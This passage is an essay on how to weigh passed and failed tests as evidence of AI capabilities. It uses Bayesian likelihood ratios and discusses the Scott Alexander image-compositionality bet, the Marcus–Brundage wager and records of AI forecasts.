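A failure can weigh more than a pass. In the machine example, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, so one failure more than cancels three passes. Ullman can therefore say without inconsistency that a few failures outweigh a high average. But his argument requires that test-takers who have the capacity rarely fail, and many adults failed some of the altered stories.

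Auxiliary factors make a failure weaker evidence. Suppose a limit on the length of answers ruins half of all attempts at random. A machine with the capacity now passes 45% of the time and one without it 30%. A pass still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but a failure multiplies them by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79, so our belief falls to 0.16 instead of 0.06. The machine's defender needs evidence that the limit ruins that many attempts, just as the critic needs evidence for his 60%. If she claims that systems with the capacity fail as often as systems without it, the ratio is 1 again, and she can't cite passes on that test either.

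Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Five independent passes multiply the odds that the machine has the capacity by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise our belief from 0.20 to about 0.655. One independent failure after that would lower it to 0.32. But if the five tests share a flaw, we can't multiply in this way. In the extreme case, any machine that passes the first test is certain to pass the others, whether or not it has the capacity, so the last four passes add nothing and our belief stays at 0.27, where the first pass left it.

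Most collections of benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If the competing explanation is that a system has learned one trick that works on all five tests, passing a sixth test on which the trick also works does not undermine that explanation, but passing a single test on which the trick fails could.

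Someone who gives the capacity a probability of exactly zero can't learn from a passed test, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But someone who gives it one chance in a million should raise that to about 65% after five independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 18. Searle's argument about programs rules out such a change. An enthusiast who is certain that a system has the capacity can't learn from its failures either.

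### Rescuing a theory

Almost anyone can protect a theory from an unwelcome result by adding an assumption. Philosophers of science call the assumption ad hoc when it does nothing except save the theory. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. Imre Lakatos asked whether a revision made new predictions and whether any of them came true.

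Many critics respond to a pass by saying that the system must have seen something similar in training. On its own, this objection predicts very little, because almost any question resembles something in the training data. A critic can make it testable by predicting that the system will fail on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after the first pass we think there is a 0.27 probability that the system has the capacity. A system with the capacity would pass the new questions 85% of the time, and one that relied on similar examples would pass 10% of the time. If the system fails, the probability falls to 0.06. If it passes, the probability rises to 0.76, and the critic loses most of the grounds for doubt.

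A requirement isn't ad hoc just because nobody mentioned it before a machine met the earlier ones. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a seminar discussion about friendship with chatbots. One student had friends they knew only through text, and noticed they had assumed, without ever putting it into words, that they would meet any of these friends who travelled nearby. They would be hurt if a friend came close and didn't get in touch. The discussion of chatbots made the student notice this expectation, but they hadn't invented it to exclude chatbots, since it already affected how they judged people.

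In principle, the likelihood ratio is the same whether someone calculates it before or after the result. Writing it down beforehand is better because people can easily adjust a number to suit a result they know, and others can't tell whether they have done so. A bet serves a similar purpose if both sides can agree on who won.

### The image bet

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the things a prompt asked for but combined them incorrectly. If a prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor thought a real solution would require an internal model of the world and might be as hard as building general AI.

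Alexander sets out the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and the other bettor would give the best available image model five prompts and look at ten images for each. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

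In September 2022, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet with its pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of them to check. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but the ten split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None thought the figure with the basketball, a robot because Imagen didn't generate people, looked like a farmer. The company also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the wording, which is a good way to stop them seeing what they expect. Nobody guessed that the bell was on the tail. Alexander accepted that he had not yet won.

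When Surge AI checked again in January 2024, DALL-E 3 got two prompts right and Midjourney, another image generator, got none. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, which proved too optimistic. Graders still disagreed. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave images from the same model only three. On the final day GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

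In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus also agrees that Alexander won the bet, but denies that the model has mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole out of parts as described. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. Within minutes Marcus found other prompts that GPT-4o failed. One described five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Marcus hadn't moved the goalposts, because he had stayed out of the bet and written in June 2022 that the general phenomenon mattered, not the specific prompts.

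But leaked prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the five scenes. So the model could combine objects in at least some new scenes, but it did worse when he asked for more objects or stranger ones. Alexander found the same with a harder prompt of his own. He suspects something like a limit on working memory but admits he can't prove it.

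Marcus predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander expects the problem to disappear once models can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt, and continue. He gives no date, so his prediction is harder to refute.

Vitor can still believe that GPT-4o lacks an internal model of the world. But if failures on the five prompts would have supported that view, then by conservation of expected evidence the successes count against it, at least slightly. They would have been stronger evidence against it if the two had published only instructions for writing the prompts and kept the wording secret until the last day.

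### The Marcus–Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a wager of his own with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide whether AI can do eight by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

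- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without invented cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre discoveries
- converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

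If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, someone in Brundage's position needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. However, both have promised to give away their own sum whoever wins, so they are betting over who picks the charity, and the odds are only a rough guide to their confidence.

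Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) had listed the code and proof tasks in almost the same words in Fortune, so Marcus had kept his standard on those two. Marcus and Brundage softened the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, and the system has to convert all 20. A system with an independent 95% chance of converting each paper would still convert all 20 only about 36% of the time. Because Marcus and Brundage announced the change before the outcome, nobody can say they made it to suit the result.

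A system can miss only two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of the three that call for Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre, which hardly any person could do. Success would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as both men agree, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because almost all people would fail too, and they have general intelligence. If Marcus's side wins because the system made no Nobel-calibre discovery, that will show very little about whether the system has general intelligence, and less than a failure to follow a film would.

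The wager is still open. When 54 people had made forecasts, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, thinking that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four of the tasks.

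Results from 2026 are relevant to at least two of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people did, and it wrote Lean proofs of open conjectures. But those games are much simpler than most video games, and proving a new theorem is different from converting somebody else's proof. The judges would have to decide how much either result counts.

### Keeping a record of predictions

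A person's past predictions are evidence of how well she estimates what a system can do without a given capacity. If she has often said that a system without it would almost certainly fail, and systems she believes lack it keep passing, she has to raise either her estimate of what such systems can do or her belief that these ones have the capacity. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander complains that the psychologist Steven Pinker has thought further gains in AI's intelligence implausible at each GPT level since 2019. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so his account is worth checking against what Pinker wrote at the time.

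Enthusiasts have made wrong predictions too. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she collected overestimated AI. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that it would be writing 90% of code within six months. She marked the first mostly false and the second false in the relevant sense. She adds that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be optimists, so her sample doesn't show that people in general expect too much of AI.

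One of Taylor's own predictions was wrong in the other direction, because by her own account she underestimated reasoning models. In 2023 she gave models a puzzle about repeating words in a sequence, and expected that even if they solved it, they would probably still fail on something similar that people find easy. Marcus's prediction about images has much the same form, so her mistake is a reason to be less sure of it.

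The number of correct predictions means little unless we know how risky they were. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that AGI wouldn't arrive that year. Many people who expect AGI soon would have predicted the same, so being right about it is little evidence for his view over theirs.

Forecasters can also have trouble scoring their own predictions. The forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she concluded that she had been wrong, but then she looked again and found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

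### Checks for an objection

Anyone who hears a critic dismiss a passed test can ask four questions. They work equally well on a defender who excuses a failure.

1. What supports the objection apart from the result? A critic who says that a system could pass without the capacity should have evidence, such as leaked questions, a simple program that also passes, or a lower score on new questions of equal difficulty.
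2. Would he say the same about people? If he withholds credit from a machine that saw the questions, he should withhold it from a student who did. If he requires something that most people can't do, a machine's failure to do it doesn't show that it lacks an ability they have.
3. Which result would change his mind? He should name one before the next test. If he would count a failure in his favour, he has to let a pass count against him. If neither would matter, he is relying on an argument about machines in general, and has to defend that argument without the scores.
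4. What did he predict about earlier systems, and was he right? The predictions that count most are those that his opponents would have expected to fail.
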